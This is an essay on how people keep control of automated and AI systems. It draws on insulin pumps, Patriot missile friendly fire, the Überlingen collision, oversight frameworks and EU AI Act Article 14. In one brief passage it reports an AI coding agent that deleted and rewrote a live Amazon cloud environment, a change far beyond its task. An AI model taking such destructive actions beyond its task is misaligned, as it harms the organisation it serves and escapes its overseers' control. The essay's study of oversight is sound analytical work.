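Some glucose sensor defects become clear only when somebody compares many wearers. By 7 January 2026, Abbott Diabetes Care had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that read too low, according to *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the FDA, the US medical-device regulator. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* (2026) reported that the FDA had classified the recall as Class I and told patients to stop using the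 affected sensors immediately.

The FDA's notice concerns people who might eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin because of a false low. It does not discuss automated pumps, but a pump that relied on such a sensor would tend to withhold insulin for the same reason. The clinician's summary would draw on that sensor too and show frequent lows. A conscientious clinician might then reduce the insulin settings, which would make matters worse. A laboratory test of long-term glucose would give the clinician evidence that doesn't depend on the sensor, as a finger prick does for the wearer.

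The manufacturer and the regulator could see what the individual wearer could not. But part of their evidence was injuries that had already happened, so their loop can protect later wearers far better than the first.

### AI in one part of the loop

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a clinic is in control if it can keep its patients' glucose in a safe range, even if nobody there directs each dose. Control in this sense requires that people can set and change goals, that the loop works, that it has enough capacity to respond to whatever happens in its environment (which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety), and that the goals of any sub-loops fit the larger goal.

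A decision loop can be divided into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and AI can take over any of these while people do the rest. With live facial recognition, software does the sensing and police officers decide whom to stop. Chin and colleagues cite wrongful arrests that resulted from inaccurate matches. In automated lending, a model decides on an application that a person filled in.

For intervention, Chin and colleagues cite press reports that in December 2025 an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a live Amazon cloud environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They count this as an agent resetting Amazon's goals. A simpler reading is that the agent had permission to make a far larger change than its task required.

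Some failures do not clearly belong to any one of the three functions. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path, so it could not choose a sensible response. Boyd's loop has a separate category for this kind of failure, orientation. An investigator using the three-part loop has to assign it to sensing or to decision-making.

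People can also lose control of decisions without an AI system taking over. Courts, for example, now face fake evidence that takes very little effort to generate and a great deal to check. If the fakes arrive faster than a court can examine them, the court can no longer do its job reliably, even though judges still make the decisions.

A failure in a sub-loop does not necessarily spread. A delivery company that loses one lorry can send another, but it may be unable to cope if an earthquake stops most of its drivers at once. The examples in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* show how control can fail at each point, but they do not measure how often it does. Chin and colleagues also leave "reliably" to be defined in each setting, so two inspectors could disagree about whether the same clinic is in control.

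### Choosing the sources

Handing over only the sensing to an agent may be less cautious than it looks. A person still makes the decision, but the agent determines much of what that person will know by choosing which sources to consult. Richard and colleagues argue that this choice gives the agent decision rights, even if nobody meant to grant them.

In one of their scenarios, a group of warships shares a map of surrounding traffic. An agent maintains the map and chooses whether to query surface radar, aircraft, submarine sensors or allied reports, based on where it calculates that information is missing. Suppose it finds an unidentified vessel, checks the radar and an allied report, and labels the vessel a fishing boat. A nearby submarine has recorded engine noise that doesn't fit that label, but the agent never queries the submarine. The officer on watch has full authority to investigate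 but sees no reason to, because the map shows a fishing boat.

The agent also decides when to stop looking, as the writing assistant does with its search. Because it both identifies and fills the gaps, a map it treats as complete may only reflect its own idea of what was missing. This also makes testing harder, because if testers change the weather in an exercise, the agent may consult different sources, and the testers cannot easily tell whether the new weather or the new sources changed the result.

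The problem can grow at the change of watch. In Richard and colleagues' scenario, the agent passes its earlier inferences and the observations to the next officer without distinguishing them. The officer may therefore mistake the inference "fishing boat" for an observation. The usual procedures don't prompt a new test because the software hasn't changed.

In another scenario, an agent reorders priorities across several levels of command as events unfold. The resulting orders can look the same whether the agent is responding correctly to new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent.

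Human staff have always filtered information for commanders, who could not make decisions if they had to review everything themselves. But a commander can learn an aide's habits and ask what the aide left out. An agent's designers could make a similar check possible by listing the sources it had available but did not consult, and by labeling its inferences. Richard and colleagues constructed these scenarios rather than observing them in the field, so the scenarios do not show how often such omissions change a decision. The omissions can occur whenever an agent selects from more sources than its user can check.

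An organisation can also automate the choice of who decides. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "orchestrator", human or AI, that divides authority between people and machines case by case. In the paper's car-factory example, the system inspects the paint on familiar parts by itself, while a person checks its work on a new type of part. An AI orchestrator can remove the human check by misclassifying a new part as familiar.

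### An outer loop without people

People run the pump's slower loops. *System-One RSI* (Fu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plays video games, in which an outer loop is automated as well. In the inner loop, a fast model answers preset questions about each image, such as whether an opponent is about to strike, and a controller uses fixed rules to turn the answers into key presses. In one action game, a typical round took about 230 milliseconds from capturing the image to choosing an action.

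Between rounds of play, a team of slower AI agents reviews the recordings and looks for the causes of mistakes. If the fast model misread an image, the agents label examples and retrain it. If the rules didn't cover a situation, they rewrite the rules or the questions. They then deploy the new version for the next round, which produces new recordings to review. A person supplies a rough description of the game and its controls at the start.

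In the game Snake, the system's average score rose from 1.30 to 7.35, although one intermediate version did worse than its predecessor. In the action game *Zenless Zone Zero*, the original model completed a scenario in two of five attempts, and both retrained models completed it in all five with almost no change in speed, though five attempts is a small sample. Fu and colleagues kept the rules fixed in their main experiments, so these gains came from retraining.

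The agents in the outer loop monitor, diagnose, decide and intervene, as a systemic overseer does, and their loop is nested around the player's. Gaube and colleagues would still not count this as human oversight, because no person is doing the overseeing. The outer loop is another sub-loop that takes recordings as inputs, aims for better play, acts by retraining and rewriting, and completes a cycle with each batch of games. Human oversight starts with the person who can reject a new version or stop the process.

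That person could not keep up with approving more than four key presses a second but might well approve each new version. The reviewer can read rewritten rules but would learn almost nothing from reading retrained weights, the numbers that determine a model's answers, and so would have to test the new model. The test needs care because the agents label both the training examples and the examples used to check the model. If they misinterpret an opponent's movement, the error can enter both sets, and the measured accuracy will still rise. In games, the score or a win provides a separate check.

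Medicine often lacks such a clear result. Suppose a manufacturer let software retune insulin pumps in the same way, using only the sensors' records. If a sensor read too low, the software would find too many lows and reduce the insulin. The wearer's glucose would rise, the false readings would climb into the normal range, and the software would record an improvement. A laboratory blood test could reveal the error if someone outside both loops ordered one.

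## Where a person can stand: in, on, over or outside the loop

A person who approves each new version of a game-playing system, but not its individual key presses, controls the system without controlling any single move. Organisations that promise "a human in the loop" often leave this difference unclear. A person's position depends on what they can do about a particular action, and when. They can be in, on, over or outside the loop, and an insulin pump can involve all four positions.

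- A person *in the loop* has to approve each action before it happens. The wearer is in the loop when the pump suggests a mealtime dose and waits for confirmation.
- A person *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop or correct it. While awake, the wearer is on the loop for background insulin.
- A person *over the loop* sets the goals and limits beforehand and reviews results in aggregate, as the clinician does every quarter.
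- A person *outside the loop* can neither approve, stop nor bound an action in time to matter. A school nurse who learns at noon about a dose the pump gave at dawn is outside the loop for that dose.

A position therefore belongs to one person and one action rather than to a whole system.

Whether a person is in or on the loop depends on what happens if they do nothing. If a hospital's software prompts a pharmacist to approve an order but sends it anyway after 30 seconds, she is on the loop, even if the button is labelled "approve". If she needs two minutes to check the order, she is outside the loop for any order that cannot be recalled. A manager who approves 500 payments with one click, after looking only at the total, is formally in the loop for each payment but has little more influence on any one of them than someone over the loop.

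Other writers use the labels differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adds "human-in-command" for people who keep ultimate authority over a system. Its example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, but the definitions above would put that researcher in the loop.

### Position and awareness

Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to mean a loss of awareness. The US Army psychologist John Hawley worked for more than 35 years with Patriot, an air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that operators become less familiar with a machine once it has taken over their tasks. When something abnormal happens, they notice it later and need longer to retake control.

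A person's position depends on what they can do, regardless of how aware they are of what the system is doing. A bank clerk who approves every payment without reading it is in the loop but largely unaware. A technician who can only watch a runaway program on a read-only screen is outside the loop, even if they understand the program perfectly.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre conflated being in the loop with being on the loop when he discussed a Tesla driver's misplaced reliance on Autopilot with Breaking Defense (2017). If the person is inattentive, he said, "you don't really have a human in the loop." Strictly, the driver was on the loop, because the car steered without needing his approval and he could take the wheel at any time, but he wasn't paying attention. Scharre's practical point stands, since the ability to intervene doesn't protect anyone if the person isn't ready to use it.

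A designer can restore a person's lost position in the loop by adding a control or more time, but awareness takes practice and good displays, and a better veto button would not bring back lost skills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

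### From in the loop to on the loop

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including defence, banking, telecoms and aviation. The usual arrangement kept people in the loop, approving actions before they were taken, but many interviewees expected a shift to supervision. None described an organisation that already worked at the next level, where people only define intent, constraints and exceptions.

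An engineering consultant for underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at the start, then taken out "incrementally" as confidence grew. He had also seen engineers extend a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, until its fail-safe stopped it. A defence architect said that national law, which requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, held his organisation back, and that he expected the law to change quickly in a war.

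These interviews are good evidence of what practitioners expect but weak evidence that the move is safe, because Bosch and colleagues chose the interviewees for variety and measured no outcomes. One pressure behind the move is that, as several interviewees described, AI output was growing faster than people could check it.

A person on the loop has to decide whether to act at all. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a planned system that would let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths and leave air traffic controllers to manage exceptions. They briefed controllers, pilots and dispatchers on its rules and gave them situations to work through. The title refers to a dilemma about when to step in. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that the aircraft need help, and one who waits for the evidence may have too little time left to use it. A controller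 in the loop doesn't face this choice, because each aircraft has to wait for the controller's answer.

### Four functions, each with its own level

A person's position relative to the loop describes their power over an action, but much of the work happens before there is an action to approve. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

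The levels for the decision function follow a ten-step scale. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, which puts the person in the loop. At step six, it gives the person a limited time to veto, which puts them on the loop. At step ten, it decides and acts without involving anyone.

The four functions correspond roughly to the steps of Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act), though analysis is narrower than Boyd's orientation, which also guides what people look for. Hawley describes Patriot's two operating modes using the parts of this loop, and the table below adapts his scheme to the four functions.

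| Function | OODA part | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Observe | Radar detects and tracks an object | The same |
| Analysing it | Orient | Software classifies the object; the crew can add outside information | The same |
| Selecting a decision | Decide | Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it | Patriot fires unless an operator halts it |
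| Carrying it out | Act | The missile flies to the target; an operator can abort it in flight | The same |

When an officer switches Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic, only one row changes. The officer gains the right to approve each shot, but the software still determines whether the screen shows an aircraft or a missile. Hawley lists that classification under "observe", which makes it look like plain seeing, but it is already an interpretation.

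The same thing happens in offices. Suppose a mortgage lender's software gathers an applicant's records and calculates a risk score, and a clerk then accepts or refuses the application. The lender can truthfully tell a regulator that a human decides, but if the clerk sees only the score, the software has done nearly all the orientation and the clerk has no basis for disagreeing with it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a similar effect in military intelligence, where early decision aids selected options for people and so narrowed what they considered before any review began.

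Parasuraman and colleagues intended their scheme as a guide to what to automate and how far. A designer first considers how a given level of automation would affect operators' workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and the consequences of an error. The scheme is less dependable as a forecast, because, as Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher Kaber, such models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex real systems, where more than information processing affects the outcome. It still works well as a checklist because it requires an organisation that claims "a human decides" to state who did the other three jobs.

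### Johnson's argument for people

James Johnson, the political scientist whose concern Raska shares, argues that machines cannot orient as well as people. If they could, automating that function might do no harm. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) concentrates on military command, and a summary he wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, fills in several steps of his argument.

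1. Sound command decisions depend on orientation. A report of troops near a border means little until someone relates it to the adversary's history, politics and likely intentions.
2. Machines cannot supply the judgement that orientation needs. They extend patterns from past data, which in war are often scarce, biased or planted by the enemy. They also lack the intuition and flexible reasoning that people use in new situations, and they cannot settle moral and political questions.
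3. Armies cannot confine machines to minor tasks. The line between a machine's prediction and a person's judgement blurs in practice, and small tactical decisions can have strategic effects.
4. As automation spreads, people therefore become more important at every level of command.

The first premise is the most secure. The third is plausible, and the mortgage clerk illustrates part of it. Most of the dispute concerns the second.

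Johnson wrote about "narrow" AI, trained for one kind of task, and part of his description is now out of date. By late 2026, language-model agents work for long periods on problems that nobody prepared them for. They propose explanations, look for evidence and change course. Johnson lists reasoning to the best explanation as something people do and machines do not, but the hospital's security agent did it when it inferred that a password had been stolen. It was wrong about the nurse, but a security officer with the same evidence could easily have made the same mistake.

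Johnson points out that an AI system would have to learn about nuclear crises from simulations, because there have been so few real ones. The shortage of data is also a problem for people, since no living general has fought a nuclear war.

The premise remains somewhat persuasive where answers are hard to check. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a government in a crisis sees only one outcome and never learns what the alternative would have brought. Strong results on checkable problems are therefore weak evidence of good judgement about an adversary who is trying to deceive. An airline-planning developer told Bosch and colleagues in an interview that if eight answers in ten are right and nobody can tell which eight, users cannot rely on any of them. But this is a reason to check answers, and it applies to human advisers too. Johnson himself leaves open whether AI will eventually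 match or surpass human intelligence.

Even if the second premise failed completely, at least four reasons for human control would remain, and they don't all support the same position.

One ground for human oversight is authority. A parliament may decide whether to go to war because citizens gave it that right, and skill at forecasting does not confer it. Values are a closely related ground. Johnson asks which national interests a country is prepared to sacrifice soldiers' lives for. A machine could estimate the consequences of each answer, and perhaps predict what voters would say, but the choice would still belong to the people who have to live with it. Both grounds allow delegation, because a government can settle its aims and limits in advance. They therefore require people over the loop and only sometimes in it.

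Accountability requires somebody to answer for the result, but this is a poor reason to assign a person to every action, because that person may end up taking the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human is held responsible for a failure that began in the machine. Holding someone accountable is fair only if they had the means and the time to act differently.

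The case for keeping a person close to the action is clearest when that person has independent knowledge. For example, the help desk knew that the nurse had phoned, which was information the agent lacked.

Johnson warns that people under stress and time pressure tend to defer to machines (automation bias), and that commanders who work with machines may become less prepared to handle surprises. These effects also complicate his conclusion, because automation could make human judgement worse while making it more important.

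### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley traces part of the problem to the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system built to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where objects are much easier to confuse. Under Patriot's early guidance, crews were not supposed to use the automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it afterward.

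*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how added automation gradually turned the crews from operators into supervisors, while their training still emphasised routine drills. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses did not cover this.

On 22 March 2003 a battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal had failed, as the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament. The crew of the battery had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to a summary of the inquiry by the UK Ministry of Defence. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path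 changed.

A minute is short, but much longer than the few seconds often associated with such decisions. According to the British summary, the crew also chose to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado by itself, because the crew needed a reason to doubt the screen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that links between air-defence systems were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone".

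The rarity of real targets could have made any crew more doubtful. The board counted about 41,000 friendly sorties and nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootings of friendly aircraft work out at roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, but they make up 18% of the 11 engagements Hawley counts by American batteries. When real targets are this rare, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the alarms false.

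After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. Later, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The officer in charge at battalion level meant only to prepare when he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The missile flew towards the false target, and its seeker picked up a US Navy F-18.

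This case is hard to classify under the definitions. No missile could fire without a human act, so the officer was mechanically in the loop. But the officer either did not know or did not remember that readying the launchers would release a missile, and an act counts as approval only if the person understands what it will do. After the launch, the operators were on the loop because they could abort the missile during its short flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

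The Air Force then took over all authority to fire. This put a person firmly in the loop, but the process was often too slow to stop a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, when people would be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot. The limited record supports him. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

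### Überlingen in 2002

The Patriot crews trusted a machine that was wrong, but a year earlier a flight crew over southern Germany had followed a person instead of a machine that was right.

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance device called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their devices coordinate, so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet.

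Roughly half a minute before the collision, TCAS issued an advisory for the Tupolev's crew to climb. The appendices to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), record the cockpit conversation. "It says 'climb'", one crew member said, and another answered, "He is guiding us down." They continued to descend and did not tell the controller about the advisory, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The 757's crew had meanwhile followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. Eight seconds before impact, according to the BFU timeline, TCAS issued an advisory for the Tupolev to increase its climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* records that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the 757 died.

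The pilots were in the loop because TCAS could not move the aircraft without them. The controller was outside the loop of the two devices because he could not see what they had advised. His instruction would have been reasonable if the 757 had stayed level. TCAS had better information about this encounter, and its advice to the two crews was safe only if both followed it. A crew that followed its own judgement or a controller's instead could cause a collision.

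The BFU report, as FlightGlobal quotes it, describes TCAS as a semi-automatic last line of defence with a single procedure, which is to follow the advisory. In effect, the pilots carry out an action that the machine has selected, without approving it. In Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme, this would be a highly automated decision with a manual action.

According to the pilot James Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, American regulations at the time required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but international regulations did not address the question. The causes that Aviation Safety Network reproduces from the investigation include incomplete and partly contradictory rules, and managers who had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677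 people aboard missed each other by 35 feet after a trainee controller contradicted a TCAS advisory, Albright reports.

The Patriot crews had learned to obey their machine, so Überlingen does not show that people should obey machines in general. TCAS relied on signals from the other aircraft, whereas Patriot's software inferred what an object was from how it flew. A crew that climbs unnecessarily can also descend a minute later, but a missile hit is irreversible.

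Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives TCAS advisories priority over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead has a reason to disobey an advisory and information that the device may lack.

### Choosing a position for each action

Kandikatla and Radeljić want people in the loop when risk is medium or high, and on the loop when it is low. This is a sensible starting point for a bank or a clinic, but it fails for an incoming ballistic missile, where the stakes are extremely high and there may be no time to ask a person. They acknowledge that review can cause harmful delays in emergencies. The choice of position must therefore depend on other properties of the action as well as its severity.

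Reversibility matters as much. If the hospital's security agent wrongly disables one account, the help desk can restore it in minutes, so a person on the loop is probably enough. If it wrongly deletes patient records, the hospital may not be able to recover them, so it should require a person's approval first. The same agent can run under both rules. Severity can also change the answer. Disabling every account in the emergency department is just as reversible as disabling one, but someone could die in the minutes before access is restored.

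The time available limits which positions a person can hold in practice. Being in the loop works only if the action can wait for the person's answer, and a veto works only if the time allowed for it is longer than the person needs to understand the situation. Where neither is possible, people can only set limits in advance or decide not to automate the action, even if someone has been named as overseer.

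Novelty is usually a reason to involve a person, since testing covers familiar cases best. Under a common rule, the system handles routine cases and refers unusual ones to a person. The rule depends on the system recognising what is unusual, and the false missile that led to the F-18's loss looked routine on the display. It also assumes that the person will do better, which is doubtful for a crew that has practised only drills.

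It also matters whether the person knows something the machine does not. An approval step adds little if the approver sees only the machine's conclusion, and in a case like Überlingen, an override based on worse information can do great harm. The mortgage clerk becomes more useful if she can phone the applicant or read the original documents. Before adding a reviewer, an organisation should be able to name the information the reviewer will have that the software lacks. If it can't, the reviewer may still provide accountability, but is unlikely to catch many errors.

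These properties can conflict, and splitting the task by action sometimes helps. An air-defence commander might let a battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles during a mass attack but require approval for anything that could be an aircraft. That split relies on the software to tell the two apart, which it failed to do in 2003. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. A battery that holds its fire on everything inside a corridor can spare an aircraft without classifying it correctly. Such a rule might have protected the Tornado, but it would have helped the F-18 only if the false missile had also appeared inside the corridor.

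## What makes an overseer's control effective

A person can be in the right place in a decision loop and still be unable to prevent harm. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU institutions' use of personal data, describes the case in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

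In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes a "veneer of human oversight" in which an organisation includes people only to meet a formal requirement and never designs the system to act on their judgement.

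### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if the person knows about the risk, can carry out the action and wants to. From this they derive four conditions, and they call an overseer effective if and only if all four hold:

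- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer means to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone affected.

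For example, a radiologist might review a program's readings of emergency head scans. One night the program reports no bleeding in a man who fell down the stairs, although he has a thin bleed along the inside of his skull. If all four conditions hold, the radiologist sees the bleed, corrects the report and phones the emergency doctor, who keeps the man in hospital. Each condition can fail while the other three hold.

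*Without causal power*, the overseer spots the bleed and corrects the report, but the patient still goes home because the program has already sent its own reading to the emergency department, where nobody looks at corrections until morning. Sterz and colleagues call such a correction a pseudo-option, and their other example is a stop button that doesn't work. An option that is merely unpleasant, such as waking a senior colleague at 3 a.m., is still real. The overseer doesn't need power over the program itself, as long as she can disregard its reading and get her own to the doctor in time.

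*Without epistemic access*, her controls work but she has no reason to use them. Her screen might show only the few slices the program selected, while the bleed is on another slice. Or she might see every slice but not the note that the man takes blood thinners, which would have made her look harder. She needs to know enough to catch the errors that matter, but she doesn't need to know how the program calculates its answer.

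An overseer who lacks *self-control* may miss a bleed on a scan even with everything she needs in front of her, because she is in the eleventh hour of her shift and the program has been right about the last 200 scans. Sterz and colleagues use the term for more than faults of character, and include the effects of severe lack of sleep and of work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Self-control in their sense doesn't require slow deliberation, so someone who hits a stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague has it.

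*Without fitting intentions*, the overseer is alert and notices a faint bright line, but her department rewards the number of scans she finishes and requires a written explanation for every override, so she signs the program's report. As Sterz and colleagues point out, having to explain decisions can make an overseer more careful. But it can also discourage overrides if only overrides need explaining.

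Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data with welfare claimants' reported income and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Management had therefore given staff an interest that conflicted with careful review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could encourage better intentions, though interface designers may not be able to stop someone with a conflicting interest.

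Each failure needs a different fix. A better display doesn't help if the program's reading has already been sent, and a faster override doesn't help an exhausted reviewer. Some causes weaken several of the conditions for effective control at once. Time pressure limits what the radiologist can find out, and it also removes her power to act if the override expires after a few seconds.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, since that varies by job. The drawback is that their definition is partly circular, because they count an overseer's knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve her aims. The hypothetical radiologist who corrected 30 of a program's errors but wrongly overruled 40 of its correct readings might have full images, a working override, a clear head and good intentions. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she must have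 lacked epistemic access, but the hospital would discover this only by counting her errors. The four conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for certifying that it works.

### Control and oversight

Sterz et al. and Gaube et al. treat intervention as part of oversight, but Manheim and Homewood separate the two. In their terms, *control* takes place before or during operation and works directly on the system to prevent failures. *Oversight* takes place at the policy and governance level, or after the fact, and often serves to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to do better.

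In the hospital, control includes a rule that blocks the program from reading children's scans and a requirement that a radiologist sign each report before release. Oversight includes a monthly audit of missed bleeds and a patient's right to have a person reconsider a decision.

Oversight can prevent harm only through control. Suppose an audit finds that a hospital's diagnostic program misses thin bleeds. Nobody is safer until someone changes the program, restricts its use or switches it off. If the hospital's contract allows none of these, the hospital has no control over the program, despite the audit. Control requires someone either to define in advance what the system may do or to judge its behavior in real time. Engineers can define this in advance for a fuel injector because they know every relevant state, but doing so is much harder for a system that encounters new situations.

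The boundary between oversight and control depends on where one draws the edge of the system. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a factory line has human inspectors at the end. One manager could describe this as an automated process with separate oversight, and another as a single system with people in the loop. The work is the same either way, and Manheim and Homewood want managers to choose a description and document what the inspectors are supposed to achieve. Real-time monitoring is hard to classify for the same reason. They count watching a running system as active oversight, but intervening in it as control.

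In a hospital, a second opinion can catch an error that the first reviewer missed through carelessness, but it won't help if neither reviewer understands the system well enough to recognise that type of error.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for a whole system of people and machines to be under meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, requires its outcomes to lead back to at least one designer or operator who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

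Suppose a hospital wants to see the patients in most danger first, but its program sorts the queue by its confidence in each reading. Large, obvious, stable bleeds go to the top, while faint, dangerous ones wait. Tracking fails even if every reading is correct. Tracing fails if an engineer at the vendor set the threshold for reporting a bleed without knowing how the hospital would use the reports, and nobody at the hospital knows the threshold exists.

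The three accounts lead to different conclusions about an insulin pump that cuts the flow at 3 a.m. while its wearer sleeps. The wearer does not meet the Sterz conditions for effective oversight of that action, because the wearer does not know about it and cannot respond. Manheim and Homewood would count the limits that engineers and the clinician set beforehand as control, and the clinician's later review as oversight. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the pump may be under meaningful human control all night if it responds to the wearer's reasons, such as avoiding dangerously low blood sugar, and the clinician or a designer understands what it will do.

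So they disagree about whether anyone must be able to act at the time. They disagree less if the Sterz conditions are applied to the clinician who chose the settings. Sterz and colleagues allow this because they consider their definition broad enough for many roles besides the overseer's. But anyone applying the conditions this way would still have to ask whether that clinician could foresee the events of this particular night.

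They also disagree about responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Tracing also ties control to a responsible person, though not necessarily the one at the screen. Manheim and Homewood do not make this link, and they warn that meeting their requirements for meaningful oversight does not necessarily secure accountability.

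The Sterz conditions are the most practical for a hospital deciding how to staff tonight's shift, because they concern what one person can do about one scan. They are less suited to a fault that no reviewer could have caught, such as the badly sorted queue. Tracking and tracing are more useful for that kind of fault because they apply to the people who designed and bought the program.

### Article 14, duty by duty

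The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In the head-scan case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The table follows the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. For the five duties in paragraph 4, the middle column follows Sterz and colleagues' comparison of the article with their conditions.

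| Paragraph | Duty | Condition it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | All four, in principle | What "effectively" means |
| 14(2) | Aim oversight at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | None directly; it sets the purpose | How much risk may remain |
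| 14(3) | Match the measures to the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in, or identifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both | Depends on the measures | Which measures suit which system |
| 14(4)(a) | Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | How much understanding is enough, and the time to use it |
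| 14(4)(b) | Enable them to remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | Fatigue, boredom and other biases; whether awareness changes behaviour |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable them to interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Understanding of the input |
| 14(4)(d) | Enable them to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control | Whether managers punish overrides |
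| 14(4)(e) | Enable them to intervene, or to stop the system in a safe state | Causal power, self-control | Whether there is time, and what is safe when stopping does harm |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, have at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Epistemic access | Whether the two work from different evidence |

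If the two-person rule is disproportionate under EU or national law, the law allows exceptions to it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

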